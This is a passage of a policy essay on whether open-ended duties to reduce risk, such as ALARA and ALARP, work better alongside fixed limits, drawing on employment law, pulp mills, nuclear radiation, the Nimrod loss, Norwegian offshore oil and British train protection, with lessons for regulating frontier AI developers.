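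The sociologist Lauren Edelman took the idea further by studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to settle what compliance meant, according to a summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. Once most large employers had these, lawyers and judges began to treat them as signs of compliance, although the statutes didn't explicitly require them.

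Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, tested how this affected court cases. They searched 989 federal opinions from the first 35 years of the Act for cases where a judge treated a policy or procedure as evidence of fairness without asking whether it worked. By 1999, judges did this in more than 35 per cent of district court opinions. For each policy a judge accepted in this way, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower, which would turn an even chance into 1 in 4. These employees did almost as badly as those whose judge had examined the policy and found it adequate.

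Some judges may have decided for the employer first and mentioned the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues can't rule that out from written opinions, but they found the effect was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. An earlier study of the same data, *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011), found that judges were most likely to defer when ruling on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives. A regulator deciding whether a developer could reasonably have done more would often be in the same position.

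Frontier safety frameworks developed in a similar way, since developers had largely defined compliance before California and New York legislated. The frameworks can still have substance, but courts and regulators have reason to check whether a framework reduces risk before giving a developer credit for having one.

In *When compliance is not the solution but the problem*, the legal scholar Doreen McBarnet describes creative compliance, a tactic that works better against precise rules than open-ended ones. A company keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and defends the result as perfectly legal. For example, a factory that may discharge a tonne of waste a day from each pipe could install a second pipe. McBarnet's paper is about tax, and she returned to the problem in *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?* (2006), following the collapse of the energy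 company Enron.

The purpose of a rule isn't always clear enough to say who has defeated it. Picciotto (2007), in *Constructing Compliance*, draws on the view that the meaning of rules can emerge and change as people apply them and argue about them. But the second pipe clearly defeats the purpose of the limit. An open-ended duty would deal with it better, because adding a pipe doesn't show that the factory couldn't reasonably discharge less. Open-ended duties are harder than limits to get round through technicalities, but easier to get round through paperwork. The same factory might satisfy a lax inspector of the duty with a well-written environmental policy.

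### Pulp mills that did more than the law required

Companies sometimes go well beyond the law. To find out why, Kagan and colleagues studied 14 mills that turn wood into pulp for paper, in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the American states of Washington and Georgia. They chose mills with a similar production process and collected figures on water pollution for 1998 and 1999. They also interviewed managers at every mill, as well as regulators and environmental activists who knew some of the mills. The sample was small, and it was not random because they picked a few mills for their good or mediocre reputations.

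The researchers could compare discharges with permits at nine mills in the United States and Canada. On average, these mills discharged 38 per cent of the organic pollution the law allowed, with a range of 18 to 85 per cent. Some of that gap was probably caution, because discharges vary and a careful manager aims below the limit so that an accident won't push the mill over it. A limit on its own can therefore produce some overcompliance, but that doesn't explain why some mills stayed much further below it than others.

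The American mills were not the cleanest, even though American regulators punished violations more often and private lawsuits were a bigger threat there. Pollution did not differ consistently between jurisdictions, and it varied as much within each one as between them. This suggests that fear of punishment was not the main explanation.

Pressure from the local community seemed to matter more. Two mills in Washington, which the researchers call TS and JF, were subject to the same laws and agencies. TS discharged 1,271 kilograms of organic pollution a day and JF about 4,726. TS was in a city, in full view of downtown offices, and its environmental manager met activists two or three times a month. The company invited them to its permit negotiations. When a pipe burst and left foam floating in the bay, the manager told both the regulators and the activists. JF was the main employer in a small,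 remote town and had much less contact with activists, though its parent company was larger than TS's.

This comparison has weaknesses. JF also ran a second, much dirtier process, so its figure is an estimate of what it would have discharged without that process. TS began to welcome activists only after its management changed, so being visible was not enough alone.

Customers strongly influenced one mill, which made pulp for nappies. European buyers worried about dioxins, toxic compounds that can form when mills bleach pulp with chlorine. The mill decided in 1989 to deal with the problem, and a decade later it had the lowest chlorinated discharges of the nine mills with comparable data.

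Before analysing the pollution figures, Kagan and colleagues also rated how committed each mill's managers were to environmental protection. Mills with more committed managers discharged less organic pollution, with a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. The mills they called "true believers" averaged 1,288 kilograms a day, and those that mainly aimed to comply with the law averaged 3,607. But companies that had been more profitable in the early 1990s also tended to have more committed managers later. With 14 mills, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of managers' attitudes from that of profitability.

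Even committed managers were limited by what customers would buy. One Canadian company invested $1 billion in new facilities and made pulp without any chlorine. But the paper was cream-coloured and cost more, and too few customers wanted it, so the mill went back to using some chlorine. It remained one of the cleanest mills in the study, but managers elsewhere regarded the experiment as a failure and didn't copy it.

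The biggest reductions came from expensive equipment that mills installed because regulators required it or because managers expected that they would. British Columbia tightened its limits on organic pollution in 1989, and between 1990 and 1999 its 22 mills cut that pollution per tonne of pulp by 91 per cent. Under regulation, the cleaner companies also knew that their competitors would have to spend the same money. In the worked example, a rule that applied to every company would largely remove the $15m loss to rivals. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to stop, so a common rule might change what a careful developer is willing to do.

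The other pressures may not carry over so well. Residents can see foam in a bay, but they can't see that a developer has turned down a second filter unless somebody publishes it. Social pressure is also weaker in some industries. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, based on interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found that social pressure was generally weak and that regulation remained essential. The pulp researchers later studied trucking in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009). Leading AI developers are more like the big mills because journalists and campaigners watch them closely, but most of what these observers see is what the companies choose to disclose.

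### Should a fixed limit accompany the duty?

The main argument for a limit is that a regulator can enforce it without having to prove what was reasonable. Suppose a developer's filters let through 1 in 50 requests for help with biological weapons, and the developer insists that nothing better is practicable. Under an open-ended duty alone, the regulator would have to prove otherwise, or at least find fault with the developer's reasons. Under a limit of 1 in 100, it would need only a test result. Outsiders can also use a limit to judge a company. Activists and investors, for example, treated a serious breach of a mill's permit as a sign that its managers were incompetent or acting in bad faith.

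Research on employers also supports adding numerical targets to a vague duty. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that agreements that held employers accountable for goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes, which had no such targets, did little.

The main argument against a limit is that companies may treat it as a target. A developer whose risk is well below the limit can cite that as proof that its model is safe enough, and a busy inspector may agree. Some researchers believe this happened in Norway's offshore oil industry, where operators came to treat their risk acceptance criteria as goals. A company may also hide how much further it could reduce risk, because the regulator might respond by lowering the limit for everyone.

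The pulp mills' record suggests that this outcome is avoidable, since on average they discharged less than 40 per cent of what their permits allowed. But their regulators kept tightening the rules, and mills often invested before a new rule took effect, so a limit that never changed would probably have reduced discharges less. The regulators also adjusted permits to what each mill could manage, so a mill far below its limit may have had a generous one.

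A limit is still worth having, because a developer that reduces risk only to the limit might have reduced it less without one. But a limit doesn't replace enforcement of the duty to reduce risk below it. A regulator that checks only whether developers meet the limit will in effect have abolished that duty.

The pulp regulators partly solved this problem by requiring some mills to file their own plans for reducing particular discharges. The regulators reviewed and sometimes renegotiated those plans, then made them binding. This goes further than pollution-planning laws that require a factory to write a plan but not to carry it out. California's law on AI frameworks includes no such review by regulators.

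## Has the duty lowered radiation doses below the legal limits?

Workers at American nuclear power plants receive far less radiation than the law allows. Their average dose fell by more than half between 1994 and 2024, while the limit stayed the same. The open-ended duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) probably caused part of the fall. But plant owners also had commercial reasons to reduce doses, and the records don't show how much each contributed. This uncertainty matters because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants to abolish the duty and expects doses to stay low without it.

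### How regulators judge compliance

Radiation protection has three principles. Justification means that an activity involving radiation must do more good than harm. Limitation means that nobody may receive more than a fixed dose. Optimisation means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are already below that limit, taking economic and social factors into account. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body, recommended an early version of optimisation in 1959, with the wording "as low as practicable".

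American law limits a worker's dose to 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year and a member of the public's to 0.1 rem. On the NRC's assumptions, each rem adds about 1 in 2,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer, so a year at the worker limit adds about 1 in 400. The open-ended duty applies below both limits. The federal code (eCFR, *Radiation protection programs*) requires every licence holder to use, "to the extent practical, procedures and engineering controls" to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable (ALARA).

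Inspectors judge compliance mainly by a plant's programme rather than by the dose it reaches. The NRC explained this in 2021, when it rejected three petitions asking it to drop ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that no dose is completely safe. A plant complies if it has reasonable measures for tracking exposures and, where necessary, reducing them. It does not have to reach the lowest possible dose or try every available method.

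This approach is easy to inspect, but it invites token compliance. A plant could have an excellent procedure for considering extra shielding and hardly ever install any. The NRC has a partial check on this because it also collects dose data for every monitored worker. It ranks plants by their collective dose over three years and considers the ranking when deciding how many hours to spend inspecting each one. A high collective dose can therefore lead to more inspection, even though it is not in itself a violation.

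### The dose record since 1994

The figures in the table come from the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*, published in March 2026. Collective dose is the sum of everyone's doses, so 100 workers who each receive 0.5 rem have a collective dose of 50 person-rem. "Exposed workers" are those with a measurable dose, and a person who works at several plants is counted only once.

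| | 1994 | 2004 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective dose per reactor (person-rem) | 203 | 100 | 71 | 53 |
| Average dose per exposed worker (rem) | 0.304 | 0.196 | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Share of exposed workers above 1 rem | 6.7% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Number of workers above 2 rem | 548 | 201 | 58 | 17 |
| Number of workers above the 5 rem limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average worker's dose was already 6 per cent of the legal limit in 1994, and is now below 3 per cent. Nobody at these reactors has received more than 4 rem in a year since 2002, or more than 3 rem since 2018. Collective dose per unit of electricity also fell by about four-fifths, so the reactors did not reduce doses simply by running less.

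In the early 1990s the ICRP cut its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2 rem a year over five years. The NRC kept its legal limit at 5 rem, but nearly every American reactor worker now receives less than 2 rem a year.

However, doses have stopped falling. Collective dose per reactor was 54 person-rem in 2016 and 53 in 2024, and the average dose per exposed worker rose slightly over the same period. Further reductions may now cost too much, or plant operators may have stopped looking for them.

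Differences between plants suggest that some could still lower their doses. Boiling-water reactors expose workers to more radiation than pressurised-water reactors, because they send steam from the reactor straight to the turbines. But doses also vary widely within each type. From 2022 to 2024, boiling-water plants ranged from 64 person-rem per reactor a year at Peach Bottom to 306 at Fermi 2. Pressurised-water plants ranged from 13 at Harris to 57 at Watts Bar. Some of this variation reflects a plant's age or major repairs in those years, but all the plants are under the same duty.

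### Other reasons for the fall

Falling doses under an unchanged limit are one sign that the duty has an effect, but several other changes could have lowered doses, most obviously shorter outages. Workers receive most of their dose during outages, when they open the reactor to refuel it and carry out repairs. The Harris plant recorded a collective dose of 0.3 person-rem in 2023, when it had no outage, and 19.7 person-rem in 2024, when it shut down for 33 days to refuel. Shorter outages also let the owner sell more electricity, so owners have a reason to shorten them even without the duty.

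The NRC's figures allow a rough check on this explanation. Between 1994 and 2001, reactors' output rose from 79 to 91 per cent of the maximum, which implies that they spent much less time out of service. Over the same period, the collective dose per reactor almost halved, from 203 to 107 person-rem. By 2024 the dose had halved again, but output had risen only to 93 per cent. Less time out of service could therefore explain much of the first fall in dose but little of the second, unless the work that plants do during outages has changed a great deal.

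Some of that work has changed. The NRC notes that utilities have finished the tasks they began after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. This would have reduced exposure, but it is unlikely to explain a fall that continued until 2016. Plants have also learned to control the chemistry of their cooling water, which limits the build-up of radioactive cobalt in the pipes. A plant may have done this because ALARA required it to look for such measures, because lower radiation makes maintenance cheaper, or for both reasons, so better chemistry is only partly a rival explanation to the duty.

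Pressure from other companies may also have helped lower doses. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to compare plants and spread good practice, and the NRC credits utilities' programmes for sharing ways to control exposure. Owners may also have feared claims from workers who developed cancer.

The prospect of a stricter limit was probably not the main reason companies lowered doses. NRC staff proposed in 2012 to start work on one, and the commission refused, but collective dose per reactor still fell from 77 person-rem that year to 54 in 2016.

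In its annual report, the NRC says the long decline in doses suggests that plants have been applying ALARA successfully. That inference is reasonable, but the report doesn't separate ALARA's effect from the other causes. Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either, because regulators around the world have adopted the same principle.

The best evidence that ALARA changed decisions comes from the NRC's 2026 proposal to abolish it. The NRC complains that the duty has led plants to adopt any available means of reducing dose, whether or not it was reasonable. It also says that companies generally spend far more to avoid a unit of dose than the commission's own valuation would justify. Officials arguing for repeal have a reason to emphasise the burden, and companies may have spent the money partly for commercial reasons. Still, if the complaint is even partly right, ALARA has led companies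 to adopt safety measures that the legal limits did not require.

### A price for each unit of dose

The NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, in 2014 dollars. It calculates this figure by multiplying the value of preventing a death by the risk of fatal cancer from one rem. At a risk of 1 in 2,000, the figure corresponds to roughly $10 million per death prevented.

Suppose 20 workers have to replace a valve and each would receive 0.1 rem, a collective dose of 2 person-rem. Temporary lead shielding would halve that dose, but the people who install it would receive 0.2 person-rem. The shielding would avoid a net 0.8 person-rem, worth $4,160. The plant should install the shielding if it costs $3,000, but has a good reason to refuse if it costs $6,000.

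An inspector can check almost every part of this decision. Badge readings from earlier jobs show the dose workers receive near that valve and how well the shielding works, and invoices show what the shielding costs. The price placed on avoided dose is also the same for every plant, so a plant can't reject the shielding by citing its own theory of how low doses cause cancer. Unlike the British test, this one lets a plant refuse even when the cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

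The same price helps to show how strong the commercial motive is. Between 1994 and 2024, collective dose fell by 150 person-rem per reactor, a reduction worth $780,000 a year by the NRC's valuation. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $960,000 a day if electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour. Shortening an outage by one day a year would therefore be worth more to the owner than the NRC's value for the entire reduction in dose.

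A regulator could use the same approach for frontier AI. It might choose a standard test of how often people get past a model's safeguards, then set a price for each percentage point by which a developer reduces that rate. The price would depend on a disputed estimate of the harm from successful attempts, just as the price of a person-rem depends on a disputed estimate of the harm from low doses. But the regulator would make a single estimate for all developers, and outsiders could check the rest. The test would have to be hard to game, since a developer can train a model to pass a test much more easily than a nuclear plant can falsify the reading on a worker's radiation badge.

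### Reference levels for patients

Medical imaging has no dose limit for patients, because a limit might prevent someone from having a scan they need. Health authorities use diagnostic reference levels instead. They survey the typical dose hospitals give for a particular examination, such as an abdominal scan, and usually set the level so that about three-quarters of hospitals fall below it. A hospital that regularly exceeds the level should find out why and reduce its doses if it can without spoiling the images.

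This gives the open-ended duty a practical starting point without turning it into a limit on any individual scan. If the hospitals with the highest doses improve, the next survey produces a lower level, and a new group of hospitals has to explain its doses. The NRC's ranking of reactors works similarly. Both methods put little pressure on an operator in the middle of the range, even if it could halve its doses cheaply. In medicine, doses can also be cut too far, because a scan with too little radiation may be useless and have to be repeated.

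### Doses whose harm is hard to detect

The main argument against ALARA is that it makes companies spend money on reducing doses that may do no harm. About 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer at some point, so a small increase is very hard to find, as the radiation researcher David Brenner explained in WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). The NRC calculates that exposure to the full public limit for 70 years would raise a person's risk of dying of cancer from 20 per cent to 20.35 per cent. Researchers estimate risks this small by extrapolating from much higher doses, and the body's ability to repair damage may make the true risk lower.

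The duty is also vague, so the designer of a new reactor can't easily tell how much shielding will satisfy the regulator. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says this vagueness makes it hard to design reactors. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told WXXI News that ALARA was a fair idea but in practice forced companies to take increasingly strict measures.

These are good reasons to set a level below which nobody has to look for further reductions, but weaker reasons to abandon the duty for all doses below the legal limit. The NRC concluded that the science doesn't support a threshold below which radiation is harmless. It cites an analysis which found that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. The legal limit for workers is 5 rem, and 374 reactor workers received more than 1 rem in 2024.

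Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, argues that critics misunderstand the duty, which already allows companies to weigh costs. Fortune (2026) also quotes Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, who agreed that the rule can be hard to apply but had expected the NRC to keep the duty and clarify "reasonable". The NRC's $5,200 figure would have been an obvious starting point for a clarification, but the agency considered clarifying the term and decided that this would not solve the problem permanently.

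The NRC also says that ALARA imposes heavy costs, yet it expects doses to stay far below the limits without it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because both can be true only if much of the money spent on ALARA reduced doses very little. McDermott reports that the industry's trade association expects to keep doses low, and that companies have a reason to do so because work in areas of high radiation is slower and more expensive. If that reason is enough to keep doses low without ALARA, then ALARA has added little safety and should have added little cost too.

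The NRC's draft estimate of the savings is modest. It expects the whole package of changes to save industry, state regulators and itself about $10.5 million a year, although it could not quantify every effect. At $5,200 per person-rem, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel that saving. That is 30 per cent of the 2024 collective dose at all the facilities in the NRC's annual report. Even after such a large increase, doses would still be far below the limits.

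### American policy at the end of 2026

ALARA remains in force for the facilities the NRC regulates. President Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025 directed the commission to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. The commission kept the model but proposed to drop ALARA. It published the proposal on July 15, 2026 and took comments until August 31, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists February 17, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

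The proposed "graded approach" would require a plant to take specific steps as expected doses rose. For example, workers expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year would need training, and those expected to receive more than 0.5 rem would need individual monitoring. The NRC says most of these steps are already required. It also plans guidance that would let a company refuse a further measure costing more than $5,200 per person-rem, as long as doses stay within the limits.

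The commission describes this as a return to ALARA's original meaning. The cost test resembles an open-ended duty and would be easier to check than the present duty. But the test would appear in guidance, as one acceptable method among others. The regulation would define the graded approach as a way to ensure that plants don't exceed the limits, so a company confident of staying below them could argue that it doesn't have to do anything more.

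The guidance would require no analysis of public doses below 0.025 rem (0.25 millisieverts) a year. British nuclear inspectors plan to stop seeking improvements below 0.1 millisieverts, less than half that level.

The basic dose limits would stay the same, but the proposal would add ways to exceed them. With advance planning, a worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the average over several years stayed within bounds. Companies could also apply for higher public limits in particular cases. The level at which plants must act on radioactive releases would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. None of the 412 facilities in the studies the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on exceeded the existing level, so the change may mainly benefit new kinds of reactor.

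The Energy Department has its own radiation rules, and accounts conflict on whether it still uses ALARA. *DOE kills radiation safety standard* (Camacho, 2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had ended the department's use of ALARA on January 9. A week later a spokesperson denied it, saying that the standards "have not been removed or modified", according to *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order* (Exchange Monitor). The memo on the change does exist, and *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* (Campbell, Jochim and Noble, 2026) quotes its description of the change as a "significant reform".

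By July, McDermott reported that the department had already stopped using ALARA. Yet in June 2026 the department's regulation, in eCFR's *Radiation protection programs*, still required formal plans for applying it. Most likely, Wright had ordered a change that the department had not yet made in its published regulations. A contractor at one of its sites could therefore have been told to abandon ALARA while still being legally required to plan for it.

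Radiation-protection bodies still support the principle. The ICRP kept optimisation in its most recent general recommendations, in 2007, and the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, which Congress chartered to give independent advice, issued largely consistent recommendations in 2018. International safety standards also include ALARA. The NRC argues that its graded approach meets those standards because a company that follows the new regulations will have optimised its doses. Optimisation then means completing the required steps, which is much closer to complying with a limit.

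If the NRC adopts the rule, dose records from the following years will provide the missing test of whether ALARA had been holding doses down. A rise at existing plants, with no change in the amount of outage work, would be strong evidence that it had. Steady doses would support the industry's view that it has enough reasons of its own to keep doses low, although existing plants may just keep the programmes they built under the duty. The proposal would also introduce a threshold for reporting some monitoring results. Depending on where the commission sets it, many of the low doses needed for the comparison could be missing from the records.

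## What became of the duty in British and Norwegian hazardous industries?

British law gives the open-ended duty more force than American radiation rules do. An employer who does too little to reduce risk commits a crime, and one who is prosecuted must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Even so, some organisations have done too little and others too much. The team that assessed a military aircraft treated its risks as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") without properly examining the hazard that later destroyed it, while nuclear operators have paid for equipment that barely reduced radiation doses. Norway's offshore oil companies had a similar duty, but critics believe that many stopped reducing risk once they had met targets they set for themselves.

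### Enforcing the 1974 Act

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 makes it an offence for an employer to expose workers or the public to a risk that it could reasonably have reduced, even if nobody is hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum, whose badly maintained cooling towers could have released the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The prosecution did not have to show that anyone had inhaled the bacteria.

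Under section 40 of the Act, once the prosecution proves that a risk existed, the employer must show that, more likely than not, nothing further was reasonably practicable. In *R v Chargot* (2008), which followed the death of a dumper truck driver, the House of Lords confirmed that prosecutors need not identify what the employer should have done differently. This rule matters for frontier AI because a regulator may see that a model is dangerous without knowing which safeguards its developer could have built.

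A convicted employer argued in *R v Davies* (2002) that this reversed burden of proof violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because an employer chooses to run a risky business and knows better than a prosecutor what precautions it could have taken. The court also noted that the offence did not carry a prison sentence. Parliament later introduced prison sentences of up to two years for individuals, but kept the reversed burden.

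Fines have no upper limit. Since 2016, judges in England and Wales have based them partly on a company's turnover, with a starting point of £4m for the worst offences by a large company. Judges consider how much harm the company risked as well as how much it caused.

Inspectors can also order improvements or stop an activity without going to court first. Employers can appeal, and sometimes win. In *Associated Dairies v Hartley* (1979), an inspector ordered a company to give its warehouse staff free safety shoes after a truck ran over a worker's foot. The company already sold the shoes to staff at cost price. Giving them away would have cost £20,000 in the first year and £10,000 in each later year, and a tribunal cancelled the order because it thought this was too much for a fairly remote risk.

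The European Commission unsuccessfully challenged the British duty in court as too lenient. The European directive lets countries excuse employers for unforeseeable events, or for exceptional ones they could not have avoided. The Commission argued that "reasonably practicable" went further by also letting employers plead cost. In Case C-127/05, the court found that the Commission had not proved that the directive made employers liable regardless of fault, or that the British wording left workers less protected. The court rejected the challenge for lack of proof, so the judgment is only a limited endorsement of weighing safety against cost.

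### Employers who had met the standard

Prosecutions of employers who had met every specific standard are hard to find, since a broken rule is the easiest evidence to put before a jury. One case comes close. In 2007, a visitor to Warwick Castle fell to his death over the low wall of a historic bridge. Modern building rules on wall height do not apply to old bridges, and the castle's operator, Merlin Attractions, had no record of anyone falling there before. A jury still convicted Merlin, and the judge fined it £350,000. But prosecutors also criticised Merlin's risk assessment, and they brought the case only after a death.

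In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a civil case under an older law with similar wording, the employers won. Knitting factories had exposed workers to noise of 85 to 90 decibels, which damaged the hearing of some. A 1972 government code of practice had set 90 decibels as the maximum. By three votes to two, the Supreme Court held that ordinary employers could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when the danger was better understood. An official standard can therefore protect a company that does no more than meet it, at least until the company ought to know it is out of date.

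### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), later called the fire "an accident waiting to happen". Haddon-Cave (2013) explained in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the deeper causes lay in organisation and management.

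The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case to show that the Nimrod was safe to fly. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, listed and assessed the aircraft's hazards. A project team at the ministry dealt with whatever was left, and a second company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser.

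BAE presented the work as complete and the aircraft as acceptably safe, with its risks ALARP once certain recommendations were carried out. But BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and another 30 per cent "Unclassified", as the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* records. Hazard H73, one of those that nobody properly assessed, was a fire in the part of the aircraft where XV230's fire broke out.

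The ministry's team graded such an explosion "improbable". The team's leader later said that it deserved a higher grade, which would have led to further action, Army Technology reported. He called having fuel couplings and a hot air pipe in the same compartment a "fundamental design flaw". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* points out that earlier incidents should also have served as a warning. An engineer who checked the grade against the fleet's record of fuel leaks would have had reason to question it.

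In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed that had no reason to look hard for a dangerous fault, so the work became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". Thirty years of flying is weak evidence about a rare accident, for the same reason that two nuclear sites with very different risks can have identical records. The absence of any AI catastrophe so far gives a developer even weaker evidence of safety.

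The Nimrod case also shows that an independent check adds little if the checker relies on the author's summary. BAE's customers could have found the problem by counting the hazards still marked "Open". The ministry had less reason to count them than a private company would have had, because the 1974 Act covers government departments but exempts them from prosecution.

In December 2009 the Defence Secretary told the House of Commons that the government would create a separate military aviation authority and change how the ministry managed airworthiness (UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009)). The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as its example.

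### Using the cost test to take a safeguard away

"Reverse ALARP" is the use of the cost test to justify removing a safeguard or not replacing a broken one. Suppose a fire pump on an oil platform prevents £100,000 of harm a year, and a new pump costs £6m. With a disproportion factor of 10, and ignoring discounting, the operator of a new platform that will run for 25 years must spend up to £25m on the pump, so it has to fit one. If the pump breaks when the platform has five years left, the operator must spend only up to £5m, so it can argue that it need not replace the pump.

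The arithmetic is correct, but it lets safety decline as equipment ages, when fires may become more likely. Operators also tend to extend the lives of old platforms. If the operator extends this platform's life three times, by five years each time, and repeats the calculation at each extension, it will never have to replace the pump. A single calculation over the whole 20 years would have set the ceiling at £20m.

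The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does not let an operator use cost to argue against relevant good practice, whether the operator is fitting a safeguard or removing one. The operator can still remove a safeguard if the hazard has gone or if a replacement is at least as effective.

A new AI safeguard that only one developer uses would not count as established good practice, so the developer could argue for dropping it on cost alone. But a fair comparison would include only the cost of keeping the safeguard, and keeping a filter that already works usually costs much less than developing it did.

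### Norway's acceptance criteria

Norwegian regulations require offshore operators to set their own risk acceptance criteria, which they use to decide whether a risk is low enough. The operators must then reduce risk further unless the cost is significantly disproportionate to the benefit. As written, the regulations combine a limit with an open-ended duty, much as British nuclear regulation does.

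Terje Aven and Jan Erik Vinnem, two Norwegian risk researchers, argued in 2005 that the requirement to meet a numerical risk criterion had undermined the requirement to reduce risk further. Once an operator has a number to meet, its engineers use risk analysis to show that the chosen design meets it. If the criterion allows a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that an accident disables an escape route, and the engineers calculate 1 in 11,000, nobody has a reason to ask whether moving the route would reduce the chance to 1 in 50,000 for little money.

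The number is also less precise than it looks. Another team could reasonably make different assumptions about leaks and ignition and get an answer several times higher, so the difference between 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 9,000 means very little. But the operator may have to redesign the platform at 1 in 9,000 and can stop at 1 in 11,000, which encourages its analysts to look for assumptions that lower the estimate. Operators also have a reason to choose criteria that their usual designs already meet.

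Aven and Vinnem wanted operators to compare alternative designs early, while changes are still cheap, and to justify rejecting the safer ones. They relied mainly on long experience of Norwegian projects and did not compare similar platforms with and without criteria, so they could not show how much risk operators would have removed without the criteria. The regulations already required further reductions, and weak enforcement could also explain what they saw.

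Defenders of fixed criteria reply that a cost test alone could leave a few workers with a very high risk because protecting them is expensive. Criteria rule that out and give managers and unions something definite to check. In 2012 Aven himself, writing with Eirik Abrahamsen, argued that if there are to be criteria, the authorities should set them. An operator doesn't bear the full cost of an accident, so it will generally accept a higher risk than suits society.

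That argument also applies to frontier AI. Under the European Code of Practice, developers define their own acceptance criteria, as Norwegian operators do, but they have no clear duty to reduce risk further once they meet them. If Aven and Vinnem were right about Norway, the Code's weaker arrangement will probably have the same effect.

### Train protection on British railways

Inspectors, ministers and companies argued for a decade about whether British trains should have full automatic train protection (ATP). ATP continuously monitors a train's speed and brakes the train if the driver is going too fast to stop at a red signal. After a crash at Clapham Junction killed 35 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended ATP for the whole network, although faulty wiring had caused the crash and ATP would not have prevented it.

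British Rail tried the system on two routes. In 1994 British Rail and Railtrack, which had just taken over the tracks, estimated that fitting the system everywhere would cost about £14m for each death avoided. That was several times what the railway normally spent to avoid a death, and the government accepted that it was too much.

Whether the British test allowed the railway's refusal to fit ATP depended on the disproportion factor, which no law specifies. If avoiding a death is valued at a round £2m, a factor of 3 limits the required spending to £6m per death avoided, and the railway could refuse ATP. A factor of 10 raises the limit to £20m, and the railway would have had to fit ATP.

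The railway then developed a cheaper alternative, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one much too fast. It works less well at high speed, but engineers expected it to prevent about 70 per cent of the deaths that ATP would prevent.

Fitting TPWS made ATP even harder to justify. If ATP on its own costs £14m per death avoided, and TPWS already prevents 70 per cent of those deaths, ATP can prevent only the remaining 30 per cent, and its cost per further death avoided rises to about £47m. That fails the test even with a factor of 10. The order in which a company considers its options can therefore decide the result, so British nuclear inspectors have good reason to want operators to start with the safest one.

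Two fatal crashes followed the decision. In September 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and seven people died. The train was on one of the trial routes and had ATP, but the equipment was switched off, and the older warning system was out of order. A court fined the operator, Great Western Trains, £1.5m. In October 1999 another train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, and 31 people died. Its operator, Thames Trains, had rejected ATP after a cost-benefit analysis. ATP would have prevented the crash, and TPWS probably would have too.

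By then ministers had already imposed a specific rule. The Railway Safety Regulations 1999, made two months before the Ladbroke Grove crash, required train protection by the start of 2004. TPWS was enough to comply only where a full system was not reasonably practicable, so the open-ended duty continued above the new minimum. A joint inquiry after the two crashes accepted TPWS as a temporary measure and recommended a full European system for fast lines, while recognising that this would cost far more than the usual test could justify.

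The duty was partly responsible for TPWS, because it required the railway to look for an alternative after rejecting ATP. But the railway fitted TPWS across the network only because the regulation required it. One reason is that train equipment is useless without matching track equipment, and after privatisation different companies owned the two, so each could truthfully say that fitting its own half alone would save nobody. AI developers are in a similar position when attackers can switch to a competitor's unprotected model, and a common rule deals with that better than a separate duty on each company.

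### The taskforce's case against the nuclear duty

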